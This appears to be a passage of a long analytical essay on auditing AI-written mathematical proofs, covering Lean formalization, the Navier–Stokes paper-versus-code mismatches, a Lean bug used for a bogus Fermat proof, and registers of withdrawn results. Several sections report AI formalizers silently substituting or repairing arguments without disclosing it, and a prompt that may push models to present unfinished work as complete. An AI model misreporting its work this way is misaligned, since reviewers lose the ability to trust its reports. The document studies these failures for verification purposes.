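The lack of cases would be reassuring if many AI proofs had been formalized after experts accepted them, but few seem to have been. If 20 accepted proofs had been formalized without a refutation, the true share with fatal errors could still be as high as 14%.

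AI companies increasingly formalize their results before any outside expert reads them. Anthropic says many of its recent results by Claude were formalized in parallel with the proofs. When OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, it listed them as "agent-reviewed", according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. If Lean exposes a flaw at that stage, the company can fix or drop the proof, and nobody learns whether an expert would have caught it. Someone whose formalization stalls on a gap may also publish nothing or let an AI system fill the gap.

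Many people are now eager to formalize AI proofs, and finding a fatal flaw in a famous one would make news. The lack of a striking example so far is therefore reasonable evidence that experts don't often accept flawed proofs of famous results. It is much weaker evidence about the hundreds of less prominent results that nobody outside the companies has tried to formalize.

### What gets formalized first

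People often choose to formalize results because they are famous. Maryna Viazovska and others finished formalizing her sphere-packing proofs in February 2026, four years after those proofs earned her a Fields Medal, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. People made at least four attempts to formalize the unit distance proof within months, and three succeeded. Famous proofs have usually had more readers than ordinary ones, so they probably have fewer errors left to find.

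Researchers also prefer fields that Lean's libraries already cover. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release had Lean proofs, Infobae reports. The share was much higher in theoretical computer science, where Chen and colleagues counted 121 problems, 99 of them (82%) with full Lean verification. If the 42% applied to all 372 problems in the release, about 23% of the problems in other fields would have had Lean proofs.

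The formalized 42% is not a representative sample of the release. Only true theorems have correct Lean proofs, so choosing results that already have one excludes every false theorem. Suppose a company releases 100 results, 42 of them with Lean proofs. An organizer who treated those 42 as a random sample would find no refutations and conclude that at most about 7% of the release was fatally flawed. But if 20% of the other 58 had fatal flaws, the true share would be about 12%. For the same reason, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew can't be used to estimate how many flaws remain in the rest.

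The mix of fields affects the measured share of flawed proofs even when the organizer formalizes accepted proofs independently. Suppose 70% of accepted proofs are in fields that are easy to formalize, where 2% are fatally flawed, and 30% are in harder fields, where 10% are. The share of all accepted proofs that are fatally flawed is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%. If 90% of the formalized proofs came from the easy fields, the organizer would expect to find only 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. Drawing proofs at random within each field and weighting the fields by their share of accepted proofs would correct this, as long as the organizer also reports the proofs in each field whose formalization is unfinished.

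Choosing papers already under suspicion would inflate the count of errors, as it would in repeat review. Tooby-Smith's case is troubling partly because he picked a paper that he expected to pass.

### From years to hours

For most of Lean's history, this indicator could give no early warning. Errors in the Higgs paper and the crystalline lemma survived for decades, mainly because nobody had tried to formalize either one. Recent proofs have been formalized far sooner. In July 2026, a mathematician sent Buzzard a 12-page AI-written counterexample to a 60-year-old question of Grothendieck about group schemes. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which an AI system produced within four hours. He checked the statement and compiled the 1,076 lines in less than five minutes.

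Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. At list prices for AI use, formalizing Theo's seven papers cost between $438 and $4,527 each, averaging about $1,950. The researchers paid a total of only about $1,200 because they used flat-rate subscriptions. At Theo's average list price, formalizing the 434 proofs needed for a round of repeat review would cost about $850,000, compared with nearly 11,000 expert hours. The organizer would still have to pay experts to check the formal statements, and some proofs would remain unfinished.

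Researchers can also recheck a formalized result whenever they build on it. For *Every n points in the plane contain (m1 + o(1)) n points* (2026), outside researchers copied 70 files of Lean code from OpenAI's proof of a five-colour theorem, compiled them from source and had the kernel check everything again before using the result in their own proof. Mathematicians rarely check an ordinary paper this thoroughly before citing it.

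To compare delays fairly, the organizer should count refutations within a fixed period after acceptance, such as 90 days, because older proofs have had more time to be refuted. Recent proofs can also make the average delay look short, since an error in a proof accepted in September can't have survived for more than three months by December.

As the delay shrinks, mathematicians may wait for Lean before reading a proof, as Buzzard did, which would leave no expert verdict to test. A journal could avoid this by paying some reviewers to submit sealed verdicts while an AI system formalizes the same proofs. Nobody would see the Lean result until the reviewers had finished. Formalizing the rejected proofs as well as the accepted ones would let the journal estimate the miss rate directly.

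Suppose a journal does this with 200 proofs, counting both unchanged and repaired proofs as sound:

| Sealed expert verdict | Sound | Refuted | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 150 | 135 | 6 | 9 |
| Reject 50 | 5 | 35 | 10 |

The miss rate is 12% (6/51) if the 9 unfinished accepted proofs are sound and the 10 unfinished rejected ones are flawed, and 30% (15/50) if the reverse is true. Apart from sampling error, the reviewers' miss rate is above the 10% threshold however the unfinished proofs turn out. By the same reasoning, their false rejection rate is between 3% and 10%.

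The journal could have these figures within days of the last sealed verdict and withhold the flawed proofs from publication. It should still report results by field. In fields where many proofs remain unfinished, the range may be too wide to be useful, and audits with planted flaws would be a better test.

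## Checking that the formal proof matches the written one

A formalization audit can count a flawed proof as sound if an AI system corrects a false step while translating the proof into code and doesn't report the change. To find these silent repairs, somebody has to check that the code is a faithful translation, meaning that its definitions, statements and arguments match those in the written proof.

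### How an error disappears

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate the problem with a simple theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof claims that −1 is a double root and 1 is a single root, so

p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)² ≥ 0,

because both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. The theorem is true, but this factorization gives −1 at x = 0, where p(0) = 1. The factor x − 1 is also negative for every x below 1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which really is nonnegative when x ≥ −1.

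The researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write the wrong argument in Lean. It found the correct roots and returned a valid proof. Anyone who knew only that the code had compiled would think the written proof was correct.

A competent reader could repair this flaw by swapping the two roots, but the same thing can happen with a fatal flaw. An AI system typically drafts Lean code with the written proof as a guide, then revises the code until Lean accepts it. No step in this loop compares the argument in the code with the written one. If the written argument is invalid, a faithful translation can't compile, so the loop can succeed only by producing a different proof.

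AI systems also replace arguments that are correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a valid proof that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof changes the basis to make A diagonal, then adds the squares of its eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof skips the change of basis and adds the squares of all the entries of A. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the first method gives 9 + 1 = 10 and the second gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both proofs are right, but Lean checked only ChatGPT's. A mismatch between paper and code is therefore not evidence of an error in the paper.

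### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

OpenAI described the Lean code for its Navier–Stokes solution as formalizing "the results presented in" its paper. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where the code proves something else.

One is Lemma 8.6, about functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. N is an operator that differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. The lemma bounds the size of N⁻¹F in terms of F:

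- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size of F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F to reach the same conclusion.

The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both split F into waves with frequencies k, where k is a pair of whole numbers. Undoing N can magnify a wave by roughly 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can magnify it by another |k|ᵐ. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the waves still shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, fast enough that their sum over all k is finite. The Lean proof uses a sum with an exponent of 4 instead of 3, so it needs the extra derivative.

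The paper's short argument for four derivatives seems to work, so this mismatch probably isn't a flaw. But a mathematician who cited the four-derivative bound as "verified in Lean" would be wrong. At least two other theorems in the code have the same extra derivative.

The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. The paper considers the difference between their velocities and the difference between their pressures, and bounds a term that involves both. Let B measure the size of the velocity difference within a region of radius R, and let A measure the size of its gradient. The bounds are:

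- Paper: (C / R) × [(B + 1) × B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) × B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1) × (A / R + 1 / R²) + R^(−7/4) × B^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A. An earlier inequality in the paper shows that B can't be large unless A is. It doesn't limit A in terms of B, so it can't be used to derive the paper's bound from the Lean one. If the velocity difference were small but changed rapidly from place to place, A could be much larger than B.

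The arguments differ too. The paper relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, operators that it uses to express the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem, combined with an inequality that involves the gradient, so Lean did not check whether the paper applies the published theorem correctly. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the time interval, while the paper states its bound only for almost every moment.

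According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. ChatGPT described each mismatch in just over three minutes, but the researchers had already told it which lemma or bound worried them, which made the task much easier than searching the whole proof.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy and said its models may have produced two different proofs. This is plausible, but if it is right, the written proof has not itself been checked by machine, and referees should read it as they would any other paper.

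The researchers also think it very likely that OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, has substantial mismatches. They base this on a preliminary look and haven't published examples.

### What the hardness theorem says

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. They prove that no program can determine whether it does for every equation with nine or more unknowns. Even a program that could solve the halting problem, by predicting whether any given program will eventually stop, would fail.

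The researchers rank problems by how many nested limits a computer needs to solve them. The halting problem needs one. A computer can run a program for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops. Its answer eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell when it has settled. The textbook example needs two limits, and more complicated versions can need arbitrarily many. This is why the researchers say informally that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

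The theorem applies only to a system that, for every text, must either translate faithfully or correctly declare that no faithful translation exists. It doesn't rule out a system that sometimes answers "I can't tell". In the textbook example, such a system could ask for a proof that n exists and report a gap if the book has none, as a good referee would. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular paper is impossible to translate, or that a specialist can't check a finished translation. Only the examples give evidence about today's systems.

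### Misstated theorems

The same textbook example can produce a false translation that Lean accepts. Take the equation x + y − n = 0. It has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so the set of n without a solution is empty, and r doesn't exist. But Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. If the translation uses that function, n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring a proof that the set isn't empty.

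AI systems often misstate research-level theorems when translating them into Lean. Chen and colleagues tested their system on 143 theorems from computer science papers, using two language models. Lean accepted 97% and 99% of the translations, but another AI model judged only 57% and 62% to be both valid and faithful. By that model's judgment, about 40% of the translations Lean accepted differed in meaning from the original, though human experts might have judged some of them differently.

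Meta's project to formalize 26 textbooks failed more publicly. It produced 45,000 verified declarations and about 500,000 lines of Lean, and the paper reported that the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books. A reader who went through that book couldn't find a single statement that had been formalized accurately, according to messages quoted by Bastounis and colleagues. The project had checked whether its translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems.

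A correct formal theorem may also cover a different case from the headline result. One of the three October results that Chen and colleagues formalized concerns algebra in every positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0. Their Lean proof covers the corresponding result in characteristic zero, where that never happens. They disclose this, but a reader who only counted verified results would miss the difference.

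### Bugs in Lean

A bug in Lean can let it accept a false theorem, even one that is stated correctly. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used such a bug to produce a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which it explains in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. Lean can evaluate a function from its logical definition or by running compiled code. For one function that extracts part of a text, the two methods gave different answers when the starting position was extremely large. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text was equal to a nonempty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

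The bogus proof used a shortcut that trusts Lean's compiler, and the bug was outside the kernel. The shortcut appeared as an extra axiom in Lean's list of what the proof relied on. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch within five days. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the fix is in the 4.34.0 release candidate. According to noze, the ten main files in OpenAI's August release don't use the shortcut.

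The list of axioms may not reveal a kernel bug like the one in the Collatz case, so running several kernels is still worthwhile. The organizer should also recompile old proofs after either kind of bug is fixed. These checks don't test whether the code matches the paper.

### A reversed condition that wasn't there

A Lean proof can't always settle a dispute about what a paper says. In *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) initially reported a reversed condition in *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, OpenAI's August collection. The apparent error, mentioned earlier, came from a bar lost in PDF extraction, and they withdrew the claim in a revised version on 25 August.

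The chapter they examined is about games played by two people who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. It proves that if the players can't always win one game, their chance of winning n copies at once falls exponentially as n grows. The disputed lemma uses a procedure that picks copies one at a time. It picks another copy if the players' average chance of losing a remaining copy, given that they have won those already picked, is above δ. At least one remaining copy must then have a chance of loss above δ, and the procedure picks that one. Without the bar, the condition is that the average chance of *winning* is above δ.

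In the auditors' counterexample, δ is 10%, and the players have a 95% chance of winning both copies and a 5% chance of losing both. Under the misread condition, the procedure continues because 95% is above 10%, even though neither copy has a chance of loss above 10%. Under the condition printed in the paper, the procedure correctly stops because 5% is below 10%.

Lean had verified the chapter's main theorem without placeholders or unusual axioms. Sienicki and Sienicki compared the formal theorem with the written one and found no obvious weakening. But if the paper's condition had been reversed, an AI system could have silently corrected it in the code, and the theorem would still have compiled. The auditors settled the question by looking at the typeset page, and then proved the lemma themselves.

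They checked several other parts of the argument, including the final calculation, and found no confirmed error, but they didn't reconstruct the whole chapter.

### Comparing paper and code

An organizer should first record which versions of the paper and code to compare, since companies revise both. A specialist then makes four comparisons, reading the typeset paper rather than text extracted from it.

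| What to compare | What to look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main statement | Missing cases, extra assumptions or a weaker conclusion | Characteristic zero instead of positive characteristic |
| Definitions | Default values and objects that may not exist | The smallest number in an empty set |
| Lemma structure | Written lemmas with no Lean version, and Lean lemmas that the final proof doesn't use | A pressure estimate in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code that the main theorem apparently doesn't need |
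| Key bounds | Exponents, numbers of derivatives and what the constants depend on | Four derivatives in the paper and five in Lean |

It helps to have somebody who hasn't read the paper translate the Lean statement of the main theorem back into ordinary mathematics, because a reader who already knows the intended theorem may overlook a missing assumption. A second person can then compare the translation with the paper's theorem.

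Whenever the paper and code differ, a specialist should judge the written step on its own, without relying on the Lean version.

| What the specialist finds | What to log |
|---|---|
| Same claim and same argument | Written step checked by Lean |
| Different claim or argument, and the written step is sound | Harmless substitution |
| Different claim or argument, and the written step is wrong | Silent repair |
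| Different claim or argument, and the specialist can't tell | Unresolved |

The organizer should log every silent repair as a flaw that reviewers may have missed, classify it as fatal or repairable, and check the reviewers' reports to see whether anyone noticed it. Otherwise, a formalization audit can badly underestimate the miss rate. In the earlier example with sealed verdicts, experts accepted 135 proofs that the audit counted as sound, and their miss rate was between 12% and 30%. If five of those proofs had fatal flaws that the formalizer silently repaired, the range would rise to 20–36%.

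Comparing every step of a long proof may be unrealistic. Bastounis and colleagues call the manual work "delicate and highly time consuming", and some formalizations run to millions of lines. The organizer should instead start with the lemmas on which the main theorem most depends, then add a random sample of the rest. Random sampling alone isn't a good substitute, because if one of a paper's 60 lemmas contains a silently repaired error, a random sample of 15 has only a 25% chance of including it.

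AI systems can help choose where to look. The final review in Chen and colleagues' system compares the Lean proof with the written one. It allows changes in presentation, such as regrouping steps, but flags missing steps, unsupported assumptions and substituted arguments. Some substitutions are trivial. For example, when a proof needs a number at least as large as both A and B, the written version might use the larger of the two, while the Lean version uses A + B + 1. Chen and colleagues suggest giving AI systems more freedom to make such changes because the changes can simplify a proof. For an audit, that freedom is acceptable only if the system reports each change.

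The organizer can measure how often an AI system silently repairs a flaw while formalizing a proof. Suppose an expert plants fatal flaws in 40 written proofs, and the system formalizes all 40 theorems but reports only 24 of the flaws. It has silently repaired the other 16, or 40%. If the same system later reports 6 fatal flaws in a batch of accepted proofs, it may have silently repaired about 4 more. Like other estimates based on planted flaws, this one assumes that the system reports natural flaws as often as planted ones.

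### Is a verified theorem enough?

Some mathematicians might see little point in checking the written argument. If the formal statement is right and the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is true even if the written argument is wrong. Checking the statements is also much less work. OpenAI's August collection is 249 pages long, but noze counts only twelve main formal statements for a reader to compare with the text.

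A verified theorem can also be useful before anyone has written it up well. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge used AI systems to obtain a result about the Euler equations on 15 August and verified it in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called the AI-written proof "the most horrendous" he had seen and planned to rewrite it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*. The poor writing was no reason to doubt the theorem.

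But mathematicians use more than a paper's main theorem. They also borrow lemmas, adapt methods and try to understand why the result holds. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting, but said that as it stood "the paper doesn't teach us much". If its written argument also turned out to contain a false lemma, Lean would not protect people who borrowed that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues add that future AI systems may learn such errors if they train on the text.

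The formal proof is therefore enough for someone who needs only the theorem, but not for someone who uses the written argument. An organizer who wants to know whether experts still catch flaws has to check the written argument, because that is what the experts read. Journals could state separately whether Lean has verified the theorem and whether anyone has compared the written argument with the code.

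Bastounis and colleagues point out that somebody would still have to compare the text with the code even if an AI system replaced the original with a new one written from the Lean proof. The new text would at least start from an argument known to be valid, but the system could leave out an assumption or explain a step wrongly.

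## Tracking withdrawn, corrected and already-known results

Audits, repeat reviews and formalizations all require somebody to commission new work. It costs much less to follow the public record of companies withdrawing proofs, authors correcting them and readers pointing out that a "new" theorem had been published years earlier. But many of these events have nothing to do with whether reviewers can find fatal flaws. Even a withdrawal over a fatal flaw is hard to interpret unless the organizer knows who had checked the proof, who found the flaw and how long that took.

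### Building a register

The organizer opens an entry for every public claim of a new AI proof, including claims nobody has challenged, because calculating the share of claims that fail requires a count of all of them.

| Entry | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Dates | When the company or author made the claim, and when the full proof became public |
| Claimed status | The original wording, such as "solved" or "likely correct", with a saved copy |
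| Earlier checks | Who had checked the proof by then, and whether they checked the statement, the code or the whole argument |
| Failure | What turned out to be wrong, and whether it was fatal or repairable |
| Finder | Who found it, and whether they did so by reading, a literature search, an AI checker or formalization |
| Outcome | When the finder reported it, and when the correction or withdrawal appeared |

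Saved copies matter because the original wording may be deleted or changed. In one case below, OpenAI's researchers deleted most of their posts, and in another, the company reworded its announcement.

News reports can be unreliable about who has checked a proof. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI on releases had confirmed the October results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the same group had not endorsed them. The organizer should ask the people named as checkers what they checked.

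Each objection also needs a status of unconfirmed, confirmed or dropped. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes asking ChatGPT about one of the high-profile October results. ChatGPT called the result "a serious hallucination" that nobody should cite as a proof without a full expert audit. AI checkers raise many false objections, so this one stays unconfirmed until an expert examines the proof. Auditors thought they had found a reversed condition in OpenAI's August collection, and that objection belongs under "dropped".

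### Five kinds of failure

| Kind | What is wrong | Bearing on flaw detection |
|---|---|---|
| False theorem | The theorem as stated is false | Direct |
| Broken argument | The proof fails, but the theorem may be true | Direct |
| Known result | Somebody had already proved the theorem | None, since the proof may be sound |
| Missing attribution | The proof uses other people's ideas without credit | None, for the same reason |
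| Wrong statement | The proof works, but the abstract or announcement misdescribes the result | Little, since people who read the proof may have made no mistake |

A false theorem or a broken argument counts as a miss only if reviewers accepted the proof and the flaw was fatal. For example, a theorem that leaves out an obvious assumption is false as printed, but a specialist might fix it in one line.

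People may also disagree about whether a statement is wrong. OpenAI described part of its Yang–Mills material as completing the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. If he is right, the description is wrong even if the proof is correct.

### Ten Erdős problems with published solutions

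In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and had partial results on another eleven. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder, Bloom objected right away that Weil's post badly misrepresented what had happened. When Bloom lists a problem as open, he means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers who had repeated the claim admitted their mistake.

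The ten solutions belong under "known result". People had already written and published the proofs, so the episode isn't evidence that anyone accepted a flawed AI argument. The mistake was treating a label on a website as proof that a problem was unsolved.

The number of already-known results in the register depends on how well people search. If AI systems get better at finding old papers, readers will find that more "new" theorems were already known, even if their proof checking hasn't changed. The organizer should count these cases separately and subtract them from the total of new results.

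### OpenAI's attempt at First Proof problem 2

On 14 February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems in First Proof's first batch. Six days later, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had initially thought its attempt at problem 2 was likely correct but now believed it was incorrect. It attributed the change to First Proof's official commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

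OpenAI still thought five attempts, at problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct. It had therefore considered at least six attempts likely to be correct at some point, and had changed its mind about one within a week. One reversal in six is compatible with a true reversal rate anywhere from 0.4% to 64%.

This case is relevant to flaw detection because the people who prepared the submission apparently missed a flaw. OpenAI did not explain what the flaw was, so the label "broken argument" is provisional. The company had claimed only that the attempt was likely correct, so a register that recorded every claim as "solved" would make the failure look worse than it was.

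The version of a proof also matters, because OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify some of the proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. The verdict on a published attempt therefore reflects both the model's ability and people's selection of its work.

### The credit dispute over "Ten Advances"

OpenAI's announcement of its August collection of ten results said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Willison (2026) quoted part of that wording on 1 August. By 4 August, the version of *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* on OpenAI's website described them only as long-standing open problems.

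Two of the results caused most of the dispute, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. One gives a better upper limit on how tightly balls can fill space in very high dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof relies on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, but presents the argument as new. He accused OpenAI of research misconduct.

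The other result shows that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who coauthored the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the earlier work properly in the paper, but that the company had ignored it in its publicity.

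Each complaint needs its own entry in the register. Miller complained about missing attribution, while Fournier-Facio objected mainly to a wrong statement, since two recent papers had brought mathematicians closer to the answer. OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates to the paper.

Neither complaint was that the proofs were wrong. Miller and Fournier-Facio had to understand the arguments well enough to recognize where the ideas came from, so the dispute is weak evidence that specialists could still follow the proofs. Counting these two results as "failed AI proofs" would lead to nearly the opposite conclusion.

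### The October release and its sign error

OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A wrong sign can invalidate an argument because two terms that should cancel may add instead, and every later step that relies on the cancellation then fails.

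OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating an obsolete citation. Infobae, citing The Conversation, says that some of the corrected manuscripts had errors that invalidated their conclusions, though some of the changes sound harmless. The number of manuscripts with fatal flaws could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 17. A specialist would have to compare the old and new versions to narrow the range. This should be possible because OpenAI promised to keep earlier versions public, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

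Reports disagree about who found the sign error. One Infobae article, relaying Scientific American, credits experts, while another (Infobae, 2026) credits OpenAI. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in an internal audit. Mint credits both researchers and OpenAI, in different passages. These accounts could all be right if an outside expert reported the error and OpenAI confirmed it, or if the experts worked for OpenAI. The 14 revisions fit an audit better than a single email from a reader, though such an email could have prompted an audit. The organizer should record the finder as "disputed".

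If an outsider found the error, they found a fatal flaw in an unpolished manuscript within a day. If OpenAI's audit found it, we learn only that the company was still checking manuscripts after the release. One of the withdrawn manuscripts, about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, has 18 September in its file name. If the model finished it that day, OpenAI had 18 days to find the flaw before publishing.

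*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that all three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew lacked Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that one error had affected three papers, and he expected people to find more. But he thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean verification, Infobae reports. That would have given readers fewer unchecked proofs to deal with at once. A defender of OpenAI could say that withdrawing a paper within a day is how science should work, and that human authors often take far longer.

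The withdrawals left 719 manuscripts. Infobae still reported three withdrawals on 29 November, but its other figures date from October, so this count may also be from October. It is not clear whether OpenAI had withdrawn any more by December. OpenAI announced the first withdrawals in the repository's public change log, and an organizer could save a copy of that log on the same day every month.

### What to divide by

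Three withdrawals among 722 manuscripts sounds like a very low failure rate. Other reasonable choices give different answers:

| Count | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 withdrawn manuscripts | 722 manuscripts | 0.4% |
| 3 withdrawn manuscripts | About 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs | 0.7% |
| 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts | 722 manuscripts | 2.4% |
| 1 sign error | 372 families of related results | 0.3% |
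| 3 withdrawn manuscripts | 60 manuscripts that somebody has read closely | 5% |

The figure of 420 is based on the assumption that manuscripts lack Lean proofs at the same rate as main results, 58%. The 60 in the last row is invented, because nobody has published how many manuscripts an expert has read from beginning to end. Organizers need that number most, because readers can't find flaws in papers they haven't read.

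Infobae reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, found only seven relevant to him, and noted that Lean had verified just one. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the list of summaries, which is about 40 pages long.

Researchers in other fields have measured how common a problem is by checking every paper in a collection, rather than only listing known cases. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to papers that don't exist. Retraction Watch reports that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained such a reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

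Unpublished attempts also matter. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland thinks the company should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, and considers this a normal part of open science.

The failures affect how far people should trust the successes. Suppose, for example, that a model correctly solves 400 problems, and the company's checkers accept all 400 solutions but also accept 1% of the flawed ones.

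| | 1,000 attempts | 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions published | 400 | 400 |
| Flawed solutions produced | 600 | 3,600 |
| Flawed solutions published | 6 | 36 |
| Accepted-error share | 1.5% | 8.3% |

The two releases would look almost the same from outside, and the checkers are equally good in both. But the share of published proofs with fatal flaws is more than five times as high in the second, only because the checkers received more flawed proofs and so missed more of them.

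This calculation treats every failure as a finished but flawed proof. If the model had reported that it couldn't solve most of the 3,600 problems, the checkers would have far fewer flawed proofs to miss. But thezvi quotes a line from OpenAI's prompt telling the model that, even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". That instruction could make a model less likely to report that it is stuck. An organizer would need to know how many failed attempts were presented as complete proofs.

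But publishing thousands of flawed proofs would waste readers' time, and somebody might cite a false lemma. A company could instead publish a list of every problem it tried, with the outcome of each attempt, and give researchers a random sample of the failures. Experts could use the sample to estimate how often the checkers rejected a sound proof, and its flawed proofs would be a good source of naturally occurring flaws for audits.

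A full list should also include how OpenAI chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were too specialized, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. They suspected that the model had posed the problems itself, Infobae reports, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. If a model can keep inventing problems until it finds some it can solve, the number it solves means little by itself.

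In August, Willison remarked that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI improved on this in October by disclosing the approximate number of attempts, but it still withheld its prompts and the computing time for each problem, which its advisory group had asked AI companies to disclose, according to Engadget. First Proof avoids much of this trouble because outsiders choose the problems and announce how many there are before anybody tries them.

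### Allowing for withdrawals still to come

A recent batch of proofs always looks better than it will later, because readers have had less time to find the flaws. If the organizer knows how quickly withdrawals usually arrive, the count can allow for this. Suppose that half of all the withdrawals that will ever happen come within *h* months, half of the rest come within the next *h* months, and so on. The share that has appeared after *t* months is

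share seen = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*).

With *h* = 6, about 21% of a batch's eventual withdrawals occur within its first two months (1 − 2^(−1/3)). Four withdrawals by then would suggest an eventual total of about 19 (4 / 0.21).

This estimate is rough for two reasons. Four is a small number, and even if the 21% is exactly right, an eventual total anywhere from 7 to 46 could plausibly produce four withdrawals in two months. The answer also depends heavily on *h*:

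| Half of withdrawals come within | Share seen after two months | Eventual total if 4 seen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 37% | 11 |
| 6 months | 21% | 19 |
| 12 months | 11% | 37 |
| 24 months | 6% | 71 |

Nobody knows the right value of *h* for AI proofs, since few research-level ones are a year old. Lee points out in Information Age that some long, technical papers take years to review, so six months may be too short. AI checkers and faster formalization could reduce the *h* needed.

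The formula fails badly for the October release. With *h* = 6, only about 0.4% of a batch's eventual withdrawals should occur within a day of publication. The release had three withdrawals on its first day, which would imply an eventual total of about 780, more than the number of manuscripts. All three came from a single error, which OpenAI may have started looking for before the release, so they were neither independent nor part of a steady stream.

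The organizer can avoid some of this by counting underlying errors instead of withdrawn papers and listing the dependent papers under each error. It also helps to report the first few days separately, since a company may still be finishing its own checks then.

The time a flaw goes unnoticed should be measured from the day outsiders can first read the proof, which for Yang–Mills was 30 days after OpenAI announced the result. A flaw found on 5 December, 40 days after the announcement, would have survived only 10 days of outside reading.

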